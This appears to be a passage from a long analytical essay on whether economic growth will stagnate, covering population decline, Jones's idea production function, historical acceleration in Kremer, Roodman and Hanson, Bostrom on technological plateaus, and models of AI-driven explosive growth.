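Forecasts beyond 2100 depend mostly on what demographers assume about family size. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (IIASA, 2026) describes projections to 2300 by Samir KC, a researcher at the Austrian institute. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls 58 percent between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion, which implies an average decline of about 0.4 percent a year. Other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more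 than 15 billion. If the central scenario's decline continued, Jones's ceiling on income (with *β* = 3 and growth starting at 1 percent) would be about twice the initial level.

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make the fullest case for a long population decline in *After the Spike* (2025). In an excerpt published by Literary Hub, they suppose that the whole world eventually has 1.6 children per couple, as the United States does now. The population could then fall from 10 billion to below 2 billion within 300 years. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and on this path the total would never reach 150 billion. This could happen even if family sizes stopped falling at 1.6 children, a level already normal in many countries.

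Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, draw their main evidence against a spontaneous recovery in fertility from 26 countries where women's average lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 since 1950. The average has not returned to replacement level in any of them. Lifetime births are a better guide than yearly birth rates, which fall when women postpone having children and can rise again when they have them. Geruso and Spears add that government incentives can have large effects on the yearly rates without much changing how many children women eventually have.

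This is strong evidence against a quick recovery but weaker evidence about the next three centuries. Suppose each country had a 5 percent chance of recovering within 50 years. If the countries were independent of one another, there would still be a 26 percent chance that none of the 26 recovered in that time. The chance would be higher for countries that share media, medicine and customs, because they are not independent. Over 300 years, a country with the same 5 percent chance in every half-century would have a 26 percent chance of recovering at least once.

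### How much innovation is left?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks innovation could stop for centuries. In the Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. A shrinking economy would therefore innovate less each year and lose economies of scale, because fewer customers would share the fixed cost of a factory or complicated software.

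He estimates how much innovation remains in Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. Suppose the world economy keeps growing for 30 years and then begins to shrink for ever, halving every *H* years. If it had instead kept growing, doubling every *D* years, it would have produced the same total output as the endless decline within

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years.

Hanson treats innovation as proportional to output, so the whole decline produces only *T* years' worth of innovation at the old pace. He uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, and uses the population's halving time in place of the economy's.

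| Children per woman | Halving time | Innovation still to come, including the first 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth |
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth |

If innovation at the old pace raised income per person by 2 percent a year, 73 years' worth would raise it about fourfold. That is well above Jones's ceiling of 60 to 90 percent, partly because Hanson includes three decades of further growth before the decline and starts from a faster rate.

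A reader of Hanson's blog objected that fewer people would make innovation slower but wouldn't stop it. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as stopping. People would still invent things every year, but each year's inventions would add a smaller percentage to existing knowledge, and that percentage, which is what matters for living standards, would fall to zero. Another reader argued that innovation had made population growth possible, rather than the reverse, and that better institutions could get more ideas from fewer people. Hanson answers that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. But better institutions could at least let growth reach a higher level before it stopped, even if they couldn't keep it going forever.

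Hanson's forecast of a long pause also depends on the population decline lasting. He allows that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing workers before the economy shrinks too far, and then the number of births would no longer limit research. He also mentions life extension and artificial wombs, which could slow or reverse the decline.

Depopulation is a weak reason to expect AI to be delayed in the next few decades. Spears and Geruso report that yearly births peaked in 2012, so slightly smaller generations will begin research careers from the late 2030s. But each new generation is only a small part of the workforce, and even on the early forecast the total population won't start to fall until around 2056. Depopulation therefore matters little to anyone who expects transformative AI before then, and much more to someone who thinks developing it will take another century or two.

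### Could untapped talent make up for fewer people?

Most of the world's people have never had a realistic chance of becoming researchers. Jones himself, quoted in For Our Posterity, asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. If people who lacked that chance entered research, research effort could keep rising long after the population began to fall. For example, if the population shrank by 1 percent a year while the share of people doing research rose from 1 percent to 10 percent, the number of researchers could stay constant for 230 years.

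This is a good reason to doubt that growth will end soon, but it can't sustain growth for ever, because the share eventually stops rising. If research effort suddenly increased fivefold and the population then shrank by 1 percent a year, Jones's ceiling would rise only from 1.6 to 2.5 times today's income. Stanford GSB, the business school where Jones teaches, reports that he doesn't think education could sustain growth for ever either, because he doubts that one highly educated person could replace a billion people who include an Einstein or an Edison.

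Lower growth also doesn't have to mean hardship. IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?* summarises an argument by the demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable. Jones's result is compatible with this, since people in his model keep getting richer until they approach the ceiling.

### Could the population recover?

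Groups that have many children could eventually reverse the decline. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, which had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose such groups make up 1 percent of humanity and grow by 2 percent a year, while everyone else declines by 0.5 percent a year. The world's population would bottom out after about 130 years, at 65 percent of its starting level, and then rise. The high-fertility groups would become the majority after about 185 years.

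This depends on the children staying in the group and having large families themselves. If couples have six children each, every generation is three times as large as the last. But if two-thirds of the children leave or adopt the habits of the majority, the group doesn't grow at all. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that whole countries will recover this way. They expect even very religious societies to sustain only about 1.8 children per woman, though they accept that changes in the make-up of the population could overturn their forecast. A small group inside a country could still have far more children per woman than the national average. Such a recovery would need several generations of unusual loyalty to the group, but it would only have to succeed once, so the possibility is a serious objection to any forecast of endless decline. It would revive research only if the growing groups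 also produced researchers.

Populations have shrunk before and grown again, which is another possible reason to expect a recovery. Peter Turchin discussed this comparison with the past in "Booms and Busts", a February 2026 essay in his newsletter *Cliodynamica*. In his earlier theory of secular cycles, a population decline makes labour scarce, which raises wages and allows the next expansion.

That mechanism gives little reason to expect a recovery now, because it depends on poverty having held the population down. Today's decline comes from people choosing small families even though most of them are far richer than medieval peasants. Singapore has committed almost US$5.5 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, according to Aris, yet its fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025. Higher wages might raise fertility slightly, but nobody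 has shown that a labour shortage would bring it back to replacement in a rich country.

### Why a long slowdown is not a plateau

Even if every step of Jones's argument is right, the empty planet isn't a lasting plateau. If a population of ten billion declined by 1 percent a year, it would fall below a million after about 920 years, and nobody would be left after about 2,300 years unless the decline ended first. If the population stabilised, even at a much lower level, research would again add the same amount to *A*^*β* each year and technology would rise without limit, though perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice. If research effort stayed constant and technology initially grew by 1 percent a year, a tenfold improvement would take about 33,000 years. That could delay a difficult technology for longer than recorded history, but showing that it would never arrive requires a different argument.

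Bostrom considers what such an argument might look like, starting from what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A plateau below the posthuman level therefore requires either a barrier that no effort can overcome or a reason for the effort to cease. He examines three possible causes.

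**Physical limits.** Bostrom argues that the laws of nature appear to permit a fundamental change in the human condition, and that nothing fundamental seems to prevent people from building the necessary technology. One of his examples is control over ageing. Someone who kept a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death would live for about a thousand years on average. His argument is a strong objection to a plateau near today's level, because physics clearly allows much better medicine and machines than people now have, but it doesn't rule out a plateau at some far higher level.

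**Technical difficulty.** The necessary technologies might be possible but too hard to develop. Having many difficult steps would only cause a delay, because humanity would take them eventually. A permanent barrier would exist only if the technologies required enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors, and that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. Some writers have seen such barriers in particular fields. The sociologist Charles Perrow, for instance, argued that adding safety devices to a complex system can create new ways for it to fail. But the barrier would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, which Bostrom finds unlikely.

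A society might also become too complex to organise further research, as in Tainter's theory but with stagnation in place of collapse. Bostrom doubts that the necessary technologies would require a much more complex society than today's. He is less convincing here, since making advanced chips already takes a worldwide network of suppliers, and each improvement needs far more researchers than it once did. Still, these growing demands slow research without setting a fixed limit, so they again support delay better than a plateau.

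**A lasting global choice to stop.** Humanity might decide against further development, or create institutions that unintentionally block it. Bostrom asks how enough people would come to want this, how they could enforce it in every country and secret laboratory, and how the policy could survive for tens of thousands of years. If the policy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it would have an even chance of lasting 700 years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Even odds of lasting 10,000 years would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 14,000, and no government has been nearly that stable.

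Bostrom adds that rulers might make the ban permanent through mind control or total surveillance, but that these technologies could change human life so much that the result would already count as posthuman. This objection depends partly on where one draws the line. A state that watched everybody but otherwise left people with today's medicine, machines and lifespans would look much like a plateau, and Bostrom himself thinks such a stable political system could make a plateau last. A deliberate global halt is therefore the most plausible of the three causes, although it would need a more permanent political system than any that has existed.

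Depopulation could stop research without a physical barrier or a decision by anyone. But Bostrom's questions about a ban apply here too, because low fertility would have to be worldwide and permanent. If one region kept its population steady and continued its research, technology would keep advancing there, and other regions could copy the results.

### How stagnation could lead to collapse

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation could last for centuries or longer and would be dangerous. Stagnation might end when a single society started innovating again, so a world of many different cultures has many chances to restart growth. It would have fewer chances if its cultures became alike and all had few children and little interest in research. Meanwhile, humanity might be stuck at a level of technology it couldn't safely sustain, with weapons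 that could destroy civilisation and no adequate defences, or with an economy that used up its fossil fuels before replacing them. MacAskill compared humanity in this position to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall by staying still and is safe only at the top.

Suppose that civilisation faces a 0.1 percent chance of collapse each year until it develops better defences, which would take 100 years of research at today's pace. The total risk of collapse is then about 10 percent. If research slows to a fifth of that pace, the same work takes 500 years and the risk rises to 39 percent.

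The argument is less persuasive when the danger comes from new inventions. If a future weapon had a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation soon after its invention, slower research would postpone that risk without increasing it, and stopping research completely would avoid it. Stagnation therefore raises the risk of collapse mainly if the greatest dangers already exist and further research would reduce them. Nuclear weapons fit this description fairly well, but engineered plagues fit less well because further research could help attackers as well as defenders.

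Spears and Geruso describe a second link between stagnation and collapse. They don't expect humanity to dwindle smoothly to the last two people. A smaller population might not survive a catastrophe that a larger one would. Or progress might reverse, and people might have larger families again, as they did in the poorer past and still tend to do in poorer countries. The population could then recover, but only because life had become worse.

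If this happened repeatedly, it would be a true cycle. Prosperity would lower birth rates, a shrinking population would stop innovating and lose some of its wealth, and poverty would raise birth rates until prosperity returned. Unlike the older cyclical theories, this one doesn't depend on a shortage of farmland, so it could apply to industrial societies. It is speculative, because no society has gone through the whole sequence, and a single high-fertility group that stayed prosperous could break the cycle.

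The cycle also wouldn't keep technology within a fixed band unless each decline destroyed as much knowledge as the preceding rise had added. In Jones's equation, repeated booms and busts of the same size have about the same long-run effect as a constant population. Every boom adds to the stock of ideas, so technology keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

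## Does economic history point to acceleration instead?

In Jones's equation, growth fades once the number of researchers stops rising, but over thousands of years growth has sped up. Ten thousand years ago, world output took roughly 3,000 years to double, according to Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report. Since 1900 it has doubled every 20 to 30 years. Anyone who forecasts stagnation has to explain why this acceleration should end, and anyone who forecasts endless cycles has to explain why earlier collapses didn't prevent it.

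### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) attributed the acceleration to population. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and that anyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that whenever technology can feed more people, the population grows until average income falls back to its earlier level. The larger population then improves technology faster still.

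If *L* is the world's population, its growth rate is then proportional to *L* itself. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population, so

d*L*/d*t* = *cL*²,

where *c* is a constant that reflects how inventive people are and how many more of them each improvement can feed.

Suppose the population starts growing by 0.1 percent a year. Ordinary compound growth would double it every 693 years. In Kremer's equation, the first doubling takes only 500 years, because growth speeds up as the population grows. By then the growth rate has also doubled, so the next doubling takes 250 years, the one after that 125, and so on. These infinitely many doublings take 1,000 years in total, so the equation gives an infinite population in year 1,000. This pattern, in which doubling times keep shrinking, is called hyperbolic growth.

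The equation predicts impossibly fast growth even before the date when the population would become infinite. By about year 999 the population has doubled ten times, and the tenth doubling took less than a year, which is too fast given the length of human pregnancy. We can infer from the infinite date only that some assumption must fail before then, in this case the assumption that the population instantly grows to whatever size technology can feed.

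In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of world population estimates. They announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### How well does the rule fit?

Kremer compared population with later population growth from one million BCE to 1990 and found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. The last column below applies that rule to some of his population estimates.

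| Starting year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

This is a good fit for such a simple rule. The rule fails in the fourteenth century because of the Black Death, but that disaster and the Mongol conquests only held the world's population roughly level for two centuries and didn't return it to its level in 1000. The failure after 1960 is more important because no plague or war explains it.

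Kremer also found a natural experiment in the end of the ice age, when rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the five regions' technology ranked in exactly the order of their land area, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random.

But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate, so size may not be the whole explanation. The model also predicts population densities less accurately than it predicts the regions' ranking. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, while the estimate he used was 0.36.

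### Roodman's fit to world output

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for the same pattern in the whole economy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated world output by multiplying population by income per person. His preferred series begins in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on 400 dollars a year each, or 1.6 billion dollars, and ends in 2019 with 73.6 trillion, in 1990 prices. In simplified form, his model is

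growth rate of *Y* = *sY*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks,

where *Y* is world output, *s* sets the overall pace and *δ* (delta) is a steady gain or loss from other causes. The exponent *B* matters most. If it is zero, growth doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If it is 1, growth rises in proportion to size, as in Kremer's simple model. Any value above zero can produce an infinite date. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output makes growth about 46 percent faster.

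Roodman's main technical addition is the random shocks. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which changes all later growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account (2020), shows 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. One reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others haven't done so by 5000 CE.

When the model starts from 2019 instead, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The model gives a chance of only 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite, but that figure assumes the equation is exactly right, which Roodman doesn't believe. The date also depends on what he measures, since the same method applied to population alone gives a median of 2175.

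Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a certain date and comparing its forecast with the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90 percent of the simulated values, and since 1990 it has been unusually low relative to the forecasts. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower than it predicts.

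He also lists reasons why output can't become infinite. Inventions take time to spread, people change their behaviour as circumstances change, and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy shot upwards and then crashed to almost nothing. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than its steady recent growth suggests, and that it could leap ahead or collapse. His results are much better evidence against continued steady growth than for a change at any particular date.

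### Hanson's growth modes

Before he forecast a long pause in innovation in a shrinking world, Robin Hanson described the past as a few long periods of steady growth, with a jump in the growth rate between them. He calls these periods growth modes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates. Each new mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before it.

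A new growth mode can start long before anyone could detect it in world output. Suppose a new sector makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900. Total growth hardly speeds up at first, but the new sector is larger than all the rest after about a century, which would seem sudden to a farming society used to thinking in millennia.

Hanson asked how fast the economy would double in its next growth mode if the jump to it were as large as earlier ones. His preferred version of the model implies a doubling time of about two weeks. A simpler version, which adds up four separately growing sectors, allows anything from 18 days to four years. Both fit the data more closely than a hyperbola does, with an average error of less than 2 percent compared with 10 percent, but a closer fit is expected because they have more adjustable parameters.

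The preferred version has not forecast well. It predicted that industry would overtake the older economy in 2020, when by my calculation world output should have been growing by about 5.5 percent a year. Actual growth was about 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. The general idea of modes could still be right, because we would expect steady growth within a mode. But the idea is little help in predicting when the next jump will come, or whether there will be one.

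### Are the ancient figures good enough?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that economic growth accelerated over a long period before the Industrial Revolution. He checked the sources of the ancient data, and as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as acceleration over thousands of years.

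A small correction to one population estimate is enough to make the earlier trend disappear. In Kremer's table, the population grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and by 0.061 percent a year between 1 CE and 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if 231 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 170 million, growth was 0.041 percent a year in both periods. The larger population is 36 percent above Kremer's estimate, and one database that Roodman uses to judge reliability gives a margin of error of 75 percent either way for that date.

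Roodman tested for errors like these by raising all the early output figures in proportion to their uncertainty, then lowering them. The median date moved only between 2043 and 2050, so his forecast doesn't depend much on the ancient data. But the test doesn't show that growth was accelerating in ancient times, because the large, well-documented increase around the Industrial Revolution would give a positive *B* almost regardless of what came before.

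Garfinkel, Roodman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued about this in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Garfinkel had fitted a growth equation to population data that stopped in 1700. His estimate of the exponent ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with no acceleration or with nearly as much as Roodman found. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the exponent was 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity.

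Christiano agreed that the data were too poor to settle the matter, but he questioned whether there was one sudden transition. Historians attribute industrialisation to many changes, including new institutions, new sources of energy and organised research. If these had separate causes, they should have come at different times and made growth speed up gradually. Garfinkel replied that they do seem to have come within the same few centuries, perhaps because some of them caused others.

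Garfinkel is right that the ancient evidence is weak. Karnofsky used the accelerating pattern in his own argument about this century, but he calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Still, one past transition doesn't rule out another. Roodman told Garfinkel that growth may well have sped up in separate episodes, all of which may be over, but he didn't think this made another leap much less likely.

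### The slowdown since the 1960s

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Output growth has fallen less, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up. Davidson finds no sign that growth in the richest countries is speeding up, and some sign that it is slowing.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues from these declining rates that the fastest growth may already be behind us. The world has far more people, researchers and computing power than in the 1960s, so if size produced acceleration, growth should have sped up by now. At 3 percent a year, output has doubled nearly three times since 1960, which by Roodman's estimate should have almost tripled the growth rate.

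Open Philanthropy's summary replies that growth also slowed in the first millennium CE, perhaps because of Rome's decline, and later rose higher than ever. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the world's population didn't even double in those thousand years, so the hyperbolic theory gave little reason to expect growth to speed up. The recent slowdown is much shorter in years but longer in doublings, which are what should matter under the theory. Vinding's argument is therefore strong against smooth acceleration but weaker against Hanson's modes, in which steady growth comes before each jump.

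The estimated chance of another jump also depends on whether we count years or doublings. Farming and industry brought two jumps in 12,000 years, which gives a chance of about 1.7 percent per century. But output doubled only about 15.5 times over that period, which gives a chance of about 13 percent per doubling, or about 42 percent in a century with four doublings. Christiano prefers to count doublings because change generally comes faster when growth is faster. I think that is the better choice, but two events are far too few to make either estimate reliable.

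### Why the loop broke

The fuller version of Kremer's model includes an explanation for the slowdown. The population can grow only so fast, and once technology improves faster than that, each person becomes richer. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, for example because their time is worth more or because they spend more on each child's education. This fall in births is the main part of the demographic transition, the change from large families and early deaths to small families and long lives.

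Growth had sped up because better technology led to more people, who came up with more ideas. That process ended when better technology began mostly to make people richer, and richer people didn't have more children. Open Philanthropy's summary dates this break to about 1880 in the richer countries. Growth didn't fade at once, because the population was still rising and a growing share of it worked in research.

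The idea production function shows how one theory can give opposite results before and after the break. Suppose technology improves by 10 percent and ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones takes from modern data (*β* = 3). Each percentage point of further progress then requires about 1.33 times as much research as before.

- **Before the transition,** the population grows until income per person is back at its old level. If land accounts for a tenth of the cost of production, crowding lowers incomes only slowly, so the population can become 2.6 times as large. That is more than enough to make up for the harder ideas, and technology now grows almost twice as fast.
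- **After the transition,** suppose the population stays the same. There are no extra people to make up for the harder ideas, so technology grows about 25 percent more slowly. If the population shrinks, growth slows even more.

The acceleration in the first case isn't guaranteed. If land accounts for a third of costs, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, the population rises by only 33 percent. This exactly offsets the increased difficulty of finding ideas, so growth stays constant. Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one of its main parameters is based on recent data. Ideas may have been easier to find in the past, but nobody can measure that well enough to be sure.

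Most economists who model the very long run don't rely mainly on this loop, as Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its summary. They emphasise a single change around the Industrial Revolution, such as a shift to production methods that need less land. Their theories also explain why growth rose and then levelled off, and they give less reason to expect it to rise again.

Past acceleration is therefore a poor argument against future stagnation. If Kremer's explanation is right, growth should slow once people stop having more children as they get richer, unless something else starts to turn new ideas into more researchers. Without his explanation, we lose the main reason for thinking that a larger economy must grow faster. The acceleration is a bigger problem for the claim that history only moves in cycles, because even Garfinkel accepts that growth rose greatly around the Industrial Revolution,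 and no earlier rise in the record came close to today's level.

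## Does evidence of stagnation lower the expected impact of AI?

AI might restart the feedback loop that once accelerated growth, with machines in place of extra people. In Davidson's 2021 version, ideas raise output, higher output pays for more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas.

Slow growth supports two opposite conclusions about AI. One is that AI will probably achieve little, because computers and the internet spread almost everywhere without raising growth for long, while each new idea took more researchers to find. The other is that growth is slowing because the world can't keep adding researchers, so machines that did research would have unusually large effects.

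Computers are a good guide to the impact of AI that remains a tool. They made each scientist more productive, but the number of scientists still depended on how many people there were to train. Machines that replaced scientists would remove that limit, which computers have never done.

Expert forecasts have a similar weakness. In a survey that Davidson cites, economists expected output per person to grow by about 2.1 percent a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth would stay below 5 percent. But the survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI, so their answers are mostly evidence about growth without it.

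### When growth would accelerate

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology, *A*, is *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*), where *L* is research effort. Suppose that machines do the research, and that research effort rises with technology as *A*^*s*. If *s* is 2, for example, doubling technology quadruples research effort. The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λs* − *β*).

Growth accelerates if *λs* is greater than *β*, slows if it is smaller, and stays steady if the two are equal. Both examples below use *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3 and start with technology growing by 1 percent a year.

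- **Slowing growth, *s* = 1.** When technology doubles, research effort also doubles, but each further percentage point of progress takes eight times as much effort. Growth falls to a quarter of its former rate. The first doubling takes 150 years and the second takes another 600.
- **Accelerating growth, *s* = 4.** When technology doubles, research effort rises 16-fold, which more than makes up for the eightfold increase in difficulty. Growth doubles. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, and so on towards an impossible infinite value in year 100.

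In Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), *s* is 1 if AI automates research but people still make most goods, because output rises in proportion to technology and the stock of machines rises in proportion to output. Since Bloom and his colleagues estimate that *λ*/*β* is only about 1/3, automated research alone could not keep growth going with a constant population. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

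Even so, the effects could be large for decades. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips has been doubling about every ten months, which would allow a tenfold increase in under three years.

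Suppose automation immediately multiplied research effort by ten, and effort then grew only in line with technology, as in the first example. Technology growth would jump from 1 to 10 percent a year and then slow, taking 45 years to fall back to 1 percent. By then, technology would be 3.2 times its starting level, compared with 1.6 times under steady growth of 1 percent.

The ratio might also be higher than 1/3 for machines. The estimate may be low because average ability fell as more people entered research, whereas a company can copy its best AI system as often as it likes. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of 3/5 after allowing for this. For computer chips, they put the ratio at about 5, because chips improved five times as fast as the research workforce grew. For AI software, it seems to be above 1, which would be enough for acceleration even with *s* = 1. These two industries may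 owe part of their progress to discoveries made elsewhere, so the figures could be too high. But they show how AI research could accelerate itself even if research in general could not.

### Why automating production makes acceleration easier

If machines also make goods, better technology leads to more machines. Let *α* be the share of production that depends on machines. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which eventually pays for 1 percent more machines. Those machines raise output by a further *α* percent, which pays for more machines, and so on. The total increase in output is 1 + *α* + *α*² + … = 1/(1 − *α*) percent, so *s* = 1/(1 − *α*).

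| Work that machines do | *s* | Growth after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a constant number of human researchers | 0 | Falls to an eighth |
| Research only | 1 | Falls to a quarter |
| Research and half of production | 2 | Falls to a half |
| Research and two-thirds of production | 3 | Stays the same |
| Research and three-quarters of production | 4 | Doubles |
| Research and 95 percent of production | 20 | Rises 131,000-fold |

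(Machines already account for about a third of production, and at that share the formula gives 1.5 instead of 1. Trammell and Korinek define technology slightly differently in the two cases, but both values are far below 3.) No real economy could match the 131,000-fold increase, because other limits would apply long before then. But the table still shows why the difficulty of finding ideas matters less as machines take over more of production.

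Fully automated production could grow explosively even without new ideas. Suppose machines worth 100 units produce 50 units of output a year without human help. If their owners spend 40 of those units on more machines, and machines worth 5 units wear out, the stock grows by 35 percent a year. This kind of growth depends on whether machines can replace people in mines, in factories and on building sites as well as in offices. Evidence that research is getting harder is almost irrelevant to it.

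Natural resources would slow such an economy, though not necessarily by much at first. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of production below 5 percent. If that share stayed at 5 percent and machines did everything else, 1 percent annual growth in technology would let output grow by about 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent today. But the share might not stay that low. People use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, but if energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would reach that limit in about 32 years. Explosive growth on Earth would therefore be brief, even if it multiplied output thousands of times.

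Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar but cautious conclusion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They argued that AI that can broadly replace human labour could raise growth about tenfold, because companies can add AI workers much faster than a population can grow. They considered nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. But they were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how badly physical shortages would slow production and how quickly automation would spread, so they didn't think high confidence in explosive growth was justified.

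Stagnation could also reduce AI's impact more directly, by keeping wages too low for robots to be worth buying. Trammell and Korinek note that if wages keep rising, even expensive robots eventually become worthwhile. For example, if a robot costs ten times as much as the worker it replaces and wages grow by 2 percent a year, the two costs become equal after 116 years. But if wages levelled off 60 percent above today's, as Jones's model of a shrinking population might imply, a robot that cost twice as much as a worker today would never pay for itself unless it became cheaper. A long stagnation before AI became cheap could therefore delay its adoption almost indefinitely.

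### Tasks that machines can't do

Jones himself has made one of the best arguments for expecting smaller effects. He compares production to a chain with weak links, in which strengthening the other links achieves little. Suppose each product in a workshop needs an hour of work on each of ten tasks. If machines do nine tasks instantly but the workers stay in their old jobs, output doesn't rise, because the tenth task still takes an hour. If everyone moves to the tenth task, output rises tenfold but no further, however fast the machines become.

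The limit is therefore one divided by the share of the original work that still needs people. It is 10 if that share is a tenth and 100 if it is a hundredth. Reaching the tenfold limit in ten years would require growth of 26 percent a year, while reaching it in 50 years would require less than 5 percent. Weak links are a good reason to doubt that explosive growth would last, but not to expect small effects unless people must still do a large share of the work.

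The same reasoning could explain why two centuries of automation have produced steady growth instead of an explosion. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Trammell and Korinek describe, growth stays steady if businesses automate a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. In the workshop, halving the share of work done by humans every 35 years would double output every 35 years, or raise it by about 2 percent a year. If so, AI might just be the next stage of this long process of automation.

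Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities. Once machines have all of these abilities, they can do any new job that people could do, and no weak link is left. But Trammell and Korinek accept that new kinds of work have kept appearing, so the share of today's tasks that AI can do may make full automation look closer than it is. Customers may also want a human for childcare, sport or religious services. That preference would preserve some jobs, but it would restrain total growth only if people spent a large part of their income on such services.

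AI could also fail to speed up growth if it makes research less profitable. Companies pay for research because a new product earns money until a rival improves on it. If AI shortened that period from ten years to ten weeks, many inventions would no longer repay their cost. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this keeps growth from rising even when machines do all the research. The objection is weaker if AI also makes research much cheaper, or if governments pay for it.

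### Slow experiments and slow adoption

Some research takes time no matter how many people work on it. Suppose a project needs two months of thinking and then ten months of testing. If the thinking were instant, the project would take ten months instead of twelve, so a laboratory would finish only 20 percent more projects each year. Trammell and Korinek represent this limit as a maximum growth rate that extra research effort can approach but never exceed. They add that improving a technology may require experience using it, which accumulates only as fast as the economy produces and sells things.

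AI could still get more from experiments of the same length. If better predictions raised the share of drug candidates that work from one in ten to one in five, each round of trials would yield twice as many drugs. Laboratories could also run more trials at once or replace some with simulations. How much this helps differs greatly between fields, because plant breeders have to wait for a harvest to see their results, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for any physical process.

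Slow adoption is mainly a reason to expect AI's impact to come later. Companies need time to reorganise work, fix mistakes and decide what to trust AI with. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with popular projections of how long a task AI can complete. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as the ones AI could handle at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as the ones it could handle at Google.

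*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also tested AI on ordinary work, at the research group Epoch AI. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the two leading models scored 65 percent on average. An earlier attempt to automate one Epoch researcher's job had failed on every task. AI is therefore improving quickly at real work, but people still have to do the parts it leaves unfinished.

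Slow adoption can make a small effect on output almost invisible, but a very large effect would still raise annual growth substantially. If adoption took 30 years, an eventual 10 percent gain in output would add only 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while a tenfold gain would add about 8.

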